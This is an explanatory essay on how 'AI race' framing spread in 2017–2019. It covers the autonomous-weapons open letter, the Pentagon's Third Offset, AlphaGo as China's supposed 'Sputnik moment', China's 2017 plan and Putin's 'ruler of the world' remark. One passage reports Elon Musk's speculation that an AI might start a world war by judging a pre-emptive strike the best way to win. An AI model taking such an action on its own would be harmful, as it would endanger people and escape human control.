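# The spread of "AI race" and "AI arms race" language in policy debate, 2017–2019

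## What the race frame is, and how AI was discussed before 2017

The phrase "AI race" describes artificial intelligence as a contest between countries or companies, usually the United States and China. It became common in Washington, Silicon Valley and the English-language press between 2017 and 2019. A stronger version, "AI arms race", borrowed its vocabulary from the military build-ups of the Cold War. *Wired* ran a headline about a "new global arms race" in August 2017, and *The Wall Street Journal* ran "The New Arms Race in AI" in March 2018. The language is somewhat older, since AI researchers publicly warned of an AI arms race in 2015. By then the Pentagon was already looking to AI for a military edge.

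### Frames and the race frame

Scholars of communication call a description of this kind a frame. Most of them start from the definition in *Framing* (Entman, 1993), that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more ...", meaning more noticeable or memorable to an audience. A complete frame includes a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. In Entman's example, the Cold War frame in American foreign news, the problem was a civil war abroad, the cause was communist rebels, the moral judgement was that the rebels were atheistic aggressors, and the remedy was American support for the other side.

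Entman gave as much weight to what a frame leaves out as to what it includes. He cited an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the options were worded as lives saved, 72 percent preferred the certain rescue of 200 people to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were worded as deaths, only 22 percent chose the certain outcome, in which 400 people would die. Entman saw something similar in the American debate before the Gulf War of 1991. Politicians and reporters argued over whether to go to war immediately or to try sanctions first and probably go to war later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait hardly came up, and so won few supporters. People can disagree bitterly within a frame without questioning it. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in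 a text does not show that readers adopted it, and this applies to everything written about race talk.

The race frame presents AI development as a contest between rivals in which being first or ahead is what matters. It fits easily into Entman's scheme. The problem is that a rival is gaining, the cause is the rival's effort or one's own complacency, the judgement is usually that the rival's victory would be bad for everyone else, and the remedy is to go faster. Research budgets and visas for engineers can be debated within this frame, but whether to hurry at all cannot.

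Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, used a similar definition when they searched news articles for what they called the competition frame. In CSET's *Mainframes*, the frame covers any race between two or more governments or companies, described in military or civilian terms. Phrases that count include "arms race", "Sputnik moment", "battle for talent" and "AI rivalry". The definition is broad enough to include both arms races, in which rival states build up their militaries in response to each other, and innovation races, in which competitors try to develop or sell a technology first and which need not involve weapons. Writers of the period often switched between the two meanings.

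A second CSET brief listed the race as one of four frames for AI, alongside killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Scholars have not settled on terms for discussing such frames. Entman complained in 1993 that his colleagues defined framing casually, and *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) still finds inconsistent definitions and methods in the study of political metaphors.

### The same papers, told twice

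In October 2016 the White House published a plan for federal AI research, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. Reporters noticed its finding that China had overtaken the United States in the number of journal articles published on deep learning, the branch of AI behind most of the recent advances.

*China has now eclipsed USA in AI research* (Fung, 2016), published in *The Washington Post*, presented a count of journal articles as a contest in which two countries appeared to be "pulling away in the research race". When the *South China Morning Post* reprinted the article, its editors went further, adding a line above the text that said China "edges ahead of US in race to become the top world power" in AI. According to a picture caption on the same page, the winner would be in a prime position to set global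 norms on safety.

A few months later *The Atlantic* covered the same rise, mostly presenting Chinese researchers as colleagues. *China's Artificial-Intelligence Boom* (2017) opens with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence scheduling its 2017 meeting over Chinese New Year by mistake. The meeting had been set for late January in New Orleans, and the organisers moved it to another city and a week later because it could not go ahead without the Chinese researchers. Researchers in China and the United States had nearly equal numbers of papers accepted, which the association's president called "surprising and impressive".

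The article also quoted Andrew Ng, whose career is hard to assign to one national team. He had co-founded Google's deep learning project and was now directing research for Baidu, the Chinese search company, from an office in California. Ng thought that the cleverest new ideas about network design still came from the United States, and that Chinese researchers excelled at taking an idea and publishing many applications of it. He also pointed out that Chinese researchers usually read English, while few English speakers could read the Chinese discussion. Someone who sees AI as a race would call this an intelligence gap, while a scientist who sees a single research community would call it a translation problem that is fairly easy to fix.

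The article count measures volume, not quality, so it does not settle which version is right, though both writers reported it accurately. The two versions also overlapped somewhat, since *The Atlantic* ran its piece under a line about Chinese institutions starting to "surpass American ones". But they lead to different remedies, because a reader of the first would want to know how America can catch up, while a reader of the second might ask who is translating the papers.

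### A technology without a finish line

The number of papers was growing because the methods could do more. In machine learning, programmers supply examples of a task instead of writing out its rules, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit the examples. Deep learning does this with neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple calculations. The idea was decades old, but in 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a deep network in ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs, and made errors on about 15 percent of the images, against about 26 percent for the runner-up. The approach worked because researchers now had very large datasets and computer chips fast enough to process them. Over the next four years, researchers applied it to speech recognition, machine translation and game-playing, and the large internet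 companies built laboratories around it. With suitable data, much the same method could be used to read medical scans or sort drone footage.

Economists call a technology this broad, used across the whole economy and with no single function, a general-purpose technology. In *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put AI in this class because they thought it was closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a nuclear device or a battleship. CNAS expected AI's effects to be as uneven as those of electricity, which gave armies radio and radar, changing how they fought, but also electric detonators in place of burning fuses, which changed rather little.

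Comparing AI to electricity fits poorly with the idea of a race, because no country won electricity on a particular day. The CNAS analysts did not press this point. They noted that Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google's parent company, had likened the contest for AI leadership to the race to the moon, which the United States clearly won in July 1969.

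A technology without a finish line can still reward whoever is ahead, and CNAS gave examples. Britain's early start in the First Industrial Revolution gave it a lead that others took decades to close, and American microelectronics gave the US military a similar advantage after the 1970s. In other CNAS examples, the advantage came from using an invention well rather than from inventing it first. The French invented exploding shells, but the British and others adopted them faster and used them better. The British built the first aircraft carrier but saw it as a platform for spotter planes supporting the battleships, until the United States and Japan realized it could be used as a floating airfield.

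In 2018, it was an open question whether AI would reward an early lead. Training a system took a great deal of computing power, which favoured the rich. But running a trained system took far less, and researchers were publishing most of their work and giving away many trained models.

### The 2015 open letter

The phrase "AI arms race" reached its first large audience on 28 July 2015, when the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had helped to organise the letter. The Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) concerns weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who meet certain criteria. It excludes cruise missiles, because a human picks their targets.

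The signatories thought such weapons were feasible within years. They wrote that the key question for humanity was whether to start "a global AI arms race" or to prevent one. They argued that if any major military power pushed ahead, a race would be "virtually inevitable", because these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare materials. Every significant military would mass-produce them, and terrorists and warlords could then buy "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" on the black market. The signatories asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control" and pointed to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which most chemists and biologists had supported.

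Tegmark (2015) reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* that the first signatories included more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers. The Future of Life Institute later counted 2,981 researchers and over 17,000 other people. According to Computer Weekly's *Technology experts warn of dangers of artificial intelligence arms race*, the letter's endorsers included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who led Google's AI work. The signatories used "arms race" fairly strictly, to mean competition in one class of weapon. They did not object to progress in AI as a whole, which they expected to bring great benefits.

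### The Third Offset

By then, the Pentagon had spent several months on a plan that looked much like the first move the signatories feared. On 15 November 2014, Chuck Hagel, the secretary of defense, announced a programme of long-term investment to keep the US military's technical edge (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Hagel Unveils Defense Innovation Initiative*). It soon became known as the Third Offset strategy. In *Press Note*, FitzGerald and Brimley (2014) traced its preparation to Robert Work's confirmation as Hagel's deputy that year. Work, who had previously run CNAS, became the strategy's chief advocate.

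An offset, in Pentagon usage, makes up for an opponent's greater numbers with better technology and new ways of fighting. Work described the history of offsets in a December 2015 speech, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015). In the 1950s, the United States relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to hold off a larger Soviet army. In the 1970s, after the Soviet Union had matched the American nuclear arsenal, the Pentagon turned to conventional weapons that rarely missed. By 2015, Russia and China were close to matching the quality of American guided weapons, and Work wanted a third offset.

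He found it in AI and autonomy. He described five components:

- learning machines for jobs too fast for people, such as defence against cyber-attack;
- software that helps commanders decide;
- wearable electronics for soldiers;
- teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles;
- semi-autonomous weapons that keep working under jamming.

Work spoke more confidently than his evidence justified. Members of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, believed that AI had reached an inflection point, but Work conceded that they could not prove it. He also drew on a bank's advice to companies, in a report on robotics, that early adopters would gain an advantage and laggards would lose competitiveness. He said this conclusion applied directly to the military competition.

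Work's own word was "competition", and he was frank that nobody would win it for good. At a forum in California a month earlier, whose transcript is the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* (2015), he had put to himself the question of whether the advantage would last forty years, and answered no. In December he said that he did not mind fast followers so long as the United States was "a fast leader". A journalist in the audience then asked whether this was a "red queen's race", in which one runs to stay in place. (Work was not entirely consistent. He had closed his speech by hoping that Congress would help to "maintain a lasting advantage".)

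The signatories of the open letter spoke of a race in order to prevent one, while Work wanted to be ahead in it. Their views on the weapons themselves were closer. Work said that only humans should decide to use lethal force, with an exception for defence, as when Israel's Iron Dome picks which incoming rockets to shoot down. They disagreed more deeply about timing. The signatories believed that the race had not begun and that governments could still refuse it. Work quoted the Defense Science Board's statement that "We're already in this competition whether we like it or not", which implies that it was too late for prevention.

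Civilian officials in the same administration had other concerns. In its 2016 report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the National Science and Technology Council surveyed AI's applications and the questions it raised for society, and promised a further study of automation and jobs.

### The political setting from 2018

Work had spoken in 2015 of the return of "great power competition", and in January 2018 the Trump administration made this the official basis of American defence policy. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) put strategic competition between states ahead of terrorism as the country's main security concern. It called China a strategic competitor that used "predatory economics" against its neighbours, and accused Russia of violating its neighbours' borders. It mentioned AI only briefly, as one of eight technologies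 that would help to win future wars. Elbridge Colby, one of the officials responsible for the strategy, told reporters that it was "not a strategy of confrontation", according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018).

The trade dispute with China began in the same months. In March 2018 President Trump announced tariffs on Chinese goods after an investigation into how China acquired American technology. The first tariffs took effect in July, and China imposed its own in response. So when American officials discussed AI in 2018, China was already a named rival in defence and trade.

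The main events of the period ran as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beats Lee Sedol at Go in Seoul |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China |
| July 2017 | China's State Council issues the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan |
| September 2017 | Vladimir Putin tells Russian students that the leader in AI will rule the world |
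| January 2018 | The Pentagon releases the summary of its National Defense Strategy |
| April 2018 | Google employees' letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon drone-video programme, becomes public |
| June 2018 | Google decides not to renew its Maven contract; Ian Hogarth publishes "AI Nationalism" |
| July 2018 | The first US tariffs of the trade dispute with China take effect |
| August 2018 | A US defence act creates the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence |
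| September 2018 | Kai-Fu Lee publishes *AI Superpowers* |
| February 2019 | Trump signs an executive order on American leadership in AI |
| November 2019 | The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence publishes its interim report |

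## Whether AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment"

AlphaGo beat a South Korean Go master in 2016 and the Chinese world number one in 2017. In July 2017, the Chinese government published a national plan for AI. Western writers soon connected the plan to AlphaGo's victories, which they called China's "Sputnik moment", after the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957.

The venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee gave the familiar American version of the 1957 story in *Excerpt*, a passage from his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. Americans watched Sputnik cross the night sky, tuned in to its radio signal and worried that Soviet technology was better than theirs. The government created NASA, spent heavily on teaching science and mathematics, and landed a man on the moon twelve years after the launch. Saying that a country has had a Sputnik moment therefore means claiming that a rival's success shocked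 it, that its people concluded they were behind, and that the state began a national programme as a result. A programme can follow a shock by coincidence, so the causal claim needs its own evidence.

### The matches in Seoul and Wuzhen

Go is a Chinese game more than 2,500 years old. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround each other's stones. The board allows more positions than there are atoms in the known universe, so a computer cannot check them all. DeepMind, a British company that Google had bought in 2014, used neural networks instead. Elsa Kania's *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017) explained that AlphaGo uses one network to choose moves and another to judge positions. DeepMind trained the program on games played by human experts and then on games the program played against itself.

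In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea four games to one. Kai-Fu Lee wrote that the match drew more than 280 million Chinese viewers, while most Americans barely noticed it. He gave no source for the number, and it is unclear whether someone who watched all five games counts once or five times. The figure is high but not absurd, since it is about a third of the 840 million Chinese internet users mentioned in Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China’s New Generation of AI* (2020).

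Internet searches after the match provide better evidence. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), a study from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, cited data from the Wuzhen Institute, a Chinese research body, showing that the biggest spike in Baidu searches for "artificial intelligence" in 2016 came right after AlphaGo's victory. This suggests that many people were curious about the technology as well as the game, but it doesn't show that they were alarmed.

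Specialists also paid attention. That June, Lee Sedol joined AI experts for a session called *Human vs Machine* (2016) at a World Economic Forum meeting in Tianjin. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2016) publicised the view of one of its professors, Fei-Yue Wang, that AlphaGo marked a change in the meaning of "IT" from information technology to "Intelligent Technology".

The second match took place in Wuzhen, near Shanghai, in May 2017. Ke Jie, a 19-year-old Chinese player whom many considered the best in the world, lost all three games. This time the Chinese authorities restricted coverage. Axios (2017) reported that they had blocked live coverage of "its champion's humiliation", and Ding wrote that they had banned outlets from covering the match, perhaps to protect national pride.

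Kania's account, published within days of the match, is more precise. Official media covered the event extensively, and the censors banned only live streaming. She also suggested a different motive for the ban, that the censors may have been concerned about Google. The company had withdrawn from China in 2010 over censorship and spying, and the government still blocked its services. Whatever the motive, the comparison with Sputnik is weak here because Chinese viewers could not watch their champion lose live, whereas Americans in 1957 could see the satellite for themselves.

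### How the phrase spread

*The New York Times* published *Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?* during the week of the Wuzhen match. In it, Mozur and Markoff (2017) reported that Beijing was preparing an AI programme worth billions of dollars. Their sources were two professors who had advised the government and who declined to be named because the programme was not yet public. Several Chinese professors told them that AlphaGo had changed the tenor of official discussions about funding, though nobody in the article mentioned Sputnik. One of these professors, Zha Hongbin, who taught machine learning at Peking University, said that after AlphaGo the discussions "got much wider and more concrete", and that the government soon started a project on brain-inspired computing.

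The Sputnik comparison appeared in July, when the *Times* reported on the finished plan. Two professors who had consulted on the plan, again unnamed, described AlphaGo's mastery of Go as a Sputnik moment. According to Ding's summary of the report, they said it had prompted officials to reconsider their AI strategy immediately. Quartz noted that the professors were anonymous and made the claim more modestly, writing that the Go defeats had "played a role" in the government's ambitions.

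The two professors were well placed to know, and Zha's remarks make their account more believable. But they had helped to shape the programme they were explaining, and tracing a programme to a Sputnik moment makes its funding seem more important. The comparison is also American, so they may have chosen it for an American reporter. Because the professors were not named, other researchers could not ask them which officials had been shocked or what those officials had planned beforehand.

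Most of these qualifications disappeared as the phrase spread. Axios credited the *Times*, but Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI and wrote a weekly AI newsletter, stated outright on 24 July that "AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment" (Clark, 2017), though he then said only that the matches "helped provoke" the plan. He contrasted China's spending with American cuts to science. Ten days later, in The Verge's *China and the US are battling* (2017), AlphaGo was the "second Sputnik", and an analyst at the research firm Gartner called AI "a two-horse race". The article's evidence that AlphaGo had affected Chinese politicians came from the same two professors.

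Kai-Fu Lee's book brought the phrase "Sputnik moment" to a much larger audience. He could at least draw on experience, since he ran his fund from Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, and had watched the people around him treat AlphaGo as a challenge and an inspiration. His testimony concerns entrepreneurs and investors more than government ministers. By January 2019 the phrase seemed to be associated with him. Newsweek (2019) introduced it with "as Lee describes it" and added that after the match "the AI race was on".

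Writers also disagreed about which AlphaGo match had shocked China. Newsweek chose Ke Jie's defeat. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, chose Lee Sedol's and stated as fact that AlphaGo had taught China that AI would decide economic and military superiority, and that it was behind the West. Harvard's Belfer Center also chose Lee Sedol's and called it a jolt "as dramatic as" the Soviet launch. Whether the comparison works depends a good deal on this choice, because only Lee Sedol's match came early enough to have started China's AI plan.

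### The New Generation Plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, completed the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), an English version by a group of China specialists that included Kania, followed within two weeks. The plan sets goals for three dates, with targets in renminbi (RMB), the Chinese currency. The dollar figures below are Ding's conversions, rounded.

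| Year | Goal for Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion RMB ($22.5 billion) | Over 1 trillion RMB ($151 billion) |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion RMB ($60 billion) | Over 5 trillion RMB ($754 billion) |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion RMB ($151 billion) | Over 10 trillion RMB ($1.5 trillion) |

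These targets were steep and vaguely defined. Ding found an estimate that the core industry would produce about 15 billion RMB in 2017, so the 2020 goal required tenfold growth in three years. The best definition he could find, in an earlier government document, put chips, basic software and general research in the core industry and products such as smart cars and robots in the related industries, but he described the line between them as fuzzy. The targets also measured gross output, which includes sales between companies, so they overstated AI's contribution to national income.

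The State Council began by calling AI "a new focus of international competition" and wrote that the major developed countries were using it to strengthen their economies and protect their security. It said China therefore had to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" and build a first-mover advantage. An American reader looking for evidence of a race would have found plenty in these paragraphs.

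The State Council also admitted that China lagged behind "developed countries" in AI. It claimed that China ranked second in the world in AI papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition, but said the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. This perceived gap fits the Sputnik comparison well. The plan mentioned neither the United States nor AlphaGo. Leaving out AlphaGo proves little about its influence, because a cabinet would be unlikely to credit a foreign company's board-game program in an official plan.

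Most of the document concerns the economy and public services, including farms, factories, hospitals, courts and care for an ageing population. It presents AI as a new source of growth for a slowing economy. Other parts are more authoritarian. Officials wanted systems that could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", and they expected AI to play an "irreplaceable" part in keeping society stable.

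The State Council's plan has a short section on the military. Under a policy called military-civilian integration, universities, companies and the armed forces were to share research, platforms and standards. The State Council wanted AI to support command decisions and defence equipment, and wanted defence technology to be put to civilian use.

It also called for considerable international cooperation. Chinese companies were to work with leading foreign universities and buy or invest in foreign firms, and foreign companies were welcome to open research centres in China. The State Council endorsed open-source software and promised to take part in the "global governance of AI". Much of this would help China catch up, so a suspicious reader could see the cooperation as a way to compete.

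The State Council promised AI that was "safe, reliable, and controllable". It wanted the first ethical rules by 2020, and laws and a capacity to assess and control AI "security" by 2025 (Chinese uses one word for safety and security). It worried about jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. It did not discuss whether hurrying to lead by 2030 might make safety harder to achieve.

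### The Chinese military studies a game

The most specific evidence that AlphaGo impressed people inside the Chinese state comes from the armed forces. In April 2016, weeks after the Seoul match, military thinkers held a workshop on what the games meant for command and decision-making. Ding noted that the participants included people from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces. Chinese engineers with military ties also wrote about the program. *Where does AlphaGo go* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) lists the National University of Defense Technology among its affiliations.

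Kania, who specialised in China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), thought that the Seoul match had "captured the PLA's imagination at the highest levels". Chinese officers had usually learned from other countries' wars, but in her reading they took AlphaGo to show that a machine could do the complex analysis and strategic planning that war requires, perhaps better than a person. Some expected a battlefield "singularity", after which combat would move too fast for human minds and a person who had to approve each decision would become a liability. Kania thought it was too early to know whether the Chinese military would differ from the American one on human control of weapons.

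The officers may have read too much into the result. Go players see the whole board and obey the same rules, which is rarely true in war, and Kania herself described AlphaGo as narrow AI built for one task. Even so, the seminars show that the shock reached the senior ranks, though not that it started the military's interest in AI. Ding cited research that the Chinese military had already responded to the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy of 2014 by investing more in AI.

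### Chinese AI policy before July 2017

Ke Jie's defeat cannot have caused the New Generation Plan and at most added some publicity. Professors were already describing the coming programme to the *Times* in the week of the match, and the State Council finished the text only about six weeks after he resigned his last game.

Lee Sedol's defeat came sixteen months before the plan, which leaves enough time. But Ding, who listed the belief that Chinese AI planning began in July 2017 among four myths about China's AI strategy, found that the government had been working towards such a plan for years:

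- In 2006 the State Council issued a fifteen-year science plan with sixteen "megaprojects", large state-funded efforts in fields such as chip-making and nuclear reactors.
- In 2015 it launched Internet Plus, a campaign to spread internet technology through the economy, which Ding considered tightly linked to AI.
- In May 2016 four government agencies issued a three-year plan for the AI industry.
- Later in 2016 the State Council ranked AI sixth among 69 tasks in its five-year plan for strategic industries.
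- In February 2017 the government made "Artificial Intelligence 2.0", a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, its newest megaproject.

The three-year plan appeared only two months after the Seoul match, and four agencies are unlikely to have written it from scratch in that time. Its stated purpose was to carry out the Internet Plus policy of 2015. The plan aimed to bring Chinese AI to international parity by 2018, according to CSET's translation, *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. The New Generation Plan set much the same goal for 2020, and this later deadline does not fit the claim that the government had panicked.

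*From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) said that China's technology giants had also invested heavily in AI "well before the government set targets". Ding reported that more AI companies started in China between 2014 and 2016 than in all previous years together, and most of that period came before the match. Local governments were spending too. Tianjin, for example, announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council published its plan.

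AI did rise in the government's priorities after the Seoul match. It was not on the list of fifteen new megaprojects that officials announced in July 2016, four months after AlphaGo's win, but they added it seven months later. The delay counts against the idea that the match changed officials' thinking immediately. It is compatible with the slower influence Zha described, in which the match made officials more willing to listen to scientists who already had proposals.

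The delay also makes another influence possible. In October 2016, between those two decisions, the Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI, and Baidu searches for AI jumped again. Ding cited analysts who saw similarities between these reports and the New Generation Plan and inferred that its drafters knew the reports well. Scholars at the internet company Tencent and a government research institute wrote that China had followed the United States and Canada in issuing a national AI strategy. Ding therefore suggested, only as a reasonable hypothesis, that Chinese officials had used the American reports as a template for catching up. He warned that this might be an example of mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that a rival interprets events as one would.

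Rivalry within the Chinese government may have mattered too. The three-year plan had put four agencies in charge of the AI industry. The New Generation Plan made an office under one of them, the Ministry of Science and Technology, responsible for implementation and did not mention the other three. One researcher Ding cited thought the ministry was claiming the field for itself. If so, it would have wanted a new national plan even if AlphaGo had not won.

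The Seoul match probably made China's plan more ambitious and brought it forward somewhat, but the country would likely have produced some kind of national AI plan without it. The match did shock people in China, although even Lee conceded that the excitement there "didn't quite rival" the American reaction to Sputnik. China's sense of being behind predated AlphaGo, and its government was already paying attention to AI before the match.

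People were soon reversing the comparison and calling the Chinese plan a Sputnik moment for Washington, according to *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* in the South China Morning Post. The article asked whether the plan's arrival two months after Ke Jie's defeat was a coincidence, and answered "Perhaps".

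## Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world

On 1 September 2017, six weeks after China released its plan, Russian president Vladimir Putin said of AI, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler ..." This may be the most quoted sentence in the debate. Putin was speaking in Yaroslavl, a city northeast of Moscow, at a televised "open lesson" on science and careers for the first day of the Russian school year. The Kremlin expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch. He had just told the students that AI was the future of all humankind as well as of Russia, and that it brought huge opportunities along with threats that were hard to foresee.

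Writers who later cited the remark usually left out what Putin said next. According to Gant News, he added that it would be better if no single "pair of hands" monopolized AI. He also promised that if Russia took the lead, it would share its technology with the world, as it already did with nuclear technology. AP's *Putin* (2017) reported both points the same day, so they were easy to find. The promise was less generous than it sounds, since Russia shares its nuclear technology largely by building power stations for foreign customers. Russia was also far from the lead in AI, so Putin risked little by making the promise.

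Putin's opening remarks, published in English as the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), do not mention AI, but they help to explain his later statement about it. He told the pupils that some countries had far larger populations than Russia, and that others had much more effective technology and administration. He said Russia would have to make "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He said he was talking about competitors, not enemies, but he also had war in mind. The Moscow Times' *After Putin's AI Comments, Elon Musk Imagines World War III* (2017) quotes his prediction that once one side's drones had destroyed the other's, the loser would have to surrender. Taken as a whole, the passage sounds more like worry about falling behind than a plan to rule the world.

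### From a Russian remark to an argument about China

Writers began to change Putin's sentence almost immediately. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, noted that "some more excitable outlets" had turned it into a Russian plan to take over the world. Lin (2017) quoted it accurately but introduced it with the paraphrase that whoever mastered AI first would rule the world. Putin had said "leader", a position that can later be lost, unlike being first.

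Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, replied on Twitter on 4 September. The Moscow Times reported that he shared an article about Putin's comments and wrote: "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3 imo." In a second post he suggested that an AI, rather than a national leader, might start the war if it calculated that a pre-emptive strike was the most likely way to win. He offered this as opinion, without evidence. Like Putin, Musk assumed that states would compete for superiority in AI, but he focused on the risk of war rather than on who would win. His list of competitors began with China, which Putin had not mentioned in the passage, followed by Russia.

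The sentence then became a standard opening for articles on security. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, began *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) with it and wrote that Putin had brought AI to the forefront of international politics. He said that statements like Putin's suggested AI would have a "large and potentially deterministic influence" on the balance of power, then spent the rest of the article questioning that idea. *The AI Technology Race and Great Power Rivalry*, a paper from the think tank TRENDS, quotes Putin's sentence in its first paragraph and uses almost the same phrase as Horowitz's to describe a growing belief among business leaders, officers and officials.

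In 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the remark in an argument about China. He wrote in *The Washington Post* that the world had to choose between an AI led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one. In the passage that AllSides (2024) reproduced, he said that Putin had "darkly warned" that "the country that wins the AI race" would become the ruler of the world. Putin's remark had not mentioned a race or a winning country. Altman then mentioned China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. Axios (2024) presented an interview with him about the article as a call to beat China.

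This argument relies on both Putin's remark and China's 2017 plan, because Russia was not a plausible winner. China was a serious competitor, but its plan contained nothing about ruling the world, despite its references to first-mover advantage. Combining the two gives China's target a motive that the State Council never stated. Altman connected them by describing both governments as authoritarian, which is true, but Putin's view of what AI would bring is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted from it.

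### Russia's own position

Russian researchers published fewer than 50 peer-reviewed AI papers in 2019, against more than 2,000 from the United States and more than 1,500 from China, according to Stanford University figures reported by Fortune (2022). The totals look too low to be complete, but the gap is wide. Nocetti (2020), writing for the French think tank Ifri, titled his study of Russia in the AI race *The Outsider*.

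Putin returned to the idea in May 2019 at a Moscow school for software engineers, while describing a national AI strategy that his government was preparing. Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019) quotes him as saying that anyone who could secure "a monopoly in the field of artificial intelligence" would rule the world. This claim is easier to defend than the 2017 version, because a leader may be only slightly ahead of several rivals, while a monopolist has none. Putin and his ministers talked of investing up to $1.4 billion over the next several years. He also wanted "technological sovereignty", which in practice meant not depending on foreign suppliers.

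Putin signed the strategy that October. *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), CSET's English translation, expresses hope for Russia's "entry into the group of world leaders", which implies that Russia was outside it. The strategy complains that a few leading participants in the world market were putting up barriers to keep others out. It lists "leading positions the world over" among its goals and calls for basic research towards artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could solve as wide a range of problems as a person. But most of it concerns data, training, computer hardware and the use of AI in business and public services, and it has no section on weapons.

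The strategy called for Russian microprocessors to match foreign ones in speed and energy efficiency by 2024. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, Taiwan and other suppliers cut off its access to advanced chips. Russia's imports of chips for AI fell 84 percent from their pre-war level, according to a *Wall Street Journal* analysis republished by To Vima. Russian manufacturers now hope to make 28-nanometre chips at home by 2030, while American companies are already moving to 2 nanometres, a far more advanced process. In late 2025, Stanford ranked Russia 28th of 36 countries in AI.

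### Does the leader keep the lead?

For Putin's remark to be true, AI must confer great power, a lead in AI must last, and the leader must be able to turn that lead into political dominance. Horowitz's article is useful for assessing the remark because he took seriously the possibility that AI could have large effects and asked what history suggests about each step. He considered only narrow AI, such as AlphaGo.

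He thought AI could well make countries more powerful, both economically and militarily. Software might sort drone footage, help commanders plan, or direct swarms of cheap drones against a few expensive aircraft. But in 2018 he could not find any use of AI that had changed how armies fight. He also thought that organisation usually mattered more than equipment. In the mid-nineteenth century, every European country had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them. Like the Germans, the British and French had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft in 1940, but they lost to an army with a better idea of how to use them.

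The country with the best AI may not gain the most power from it, which is a problem for Putin's claim. Horowitz worried that this might happen to the United States. Leading militaries find it hard to justify disruptive changes when they believe they are already ahead, and the US Navy had recently chosen a drone that would refuel crewed aircraft over an advanced armed one.

Whether a lead lasts depends on how quickly others can copy the technology. Horowitz applied his "adoption capacity" theory, in which a military innovation spreads more slowly the more it costs and the more an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Commercial demand speeds up this spread. Armies gained a great deal from railways, but merchants wanted them too, so many countries soon had dense networks and none kept an advantage for long. Stealth aircraft were expensive and complex and had no civilian market, so few countries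 managed to copy them.

AI might follow either pattern. If military AI came mostly from commercial products, companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore could become leaders or close followers. Google had already made its machine-learning software, TensorFlow, public in 2015. Horowitz thought the competition would then look more like the rivalry in steel and chemicals around 1900, which involved many countries and their companies, than the race to the moon, which two governments ran. If their systems were of similar quality, armies might go back to competing on numbers.

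Alternatively, the most important systems might be purely military. Software that runs a battle at machine speed has no obvious civilian counterpart, and even image recognition has to be protected against hacking and deception before soldiers can rely on it. If such systems also needed enormous computing power, few countries could copy them, and whoever adopted them early would gain much more. Horowitz did not say which outcome was more likely.

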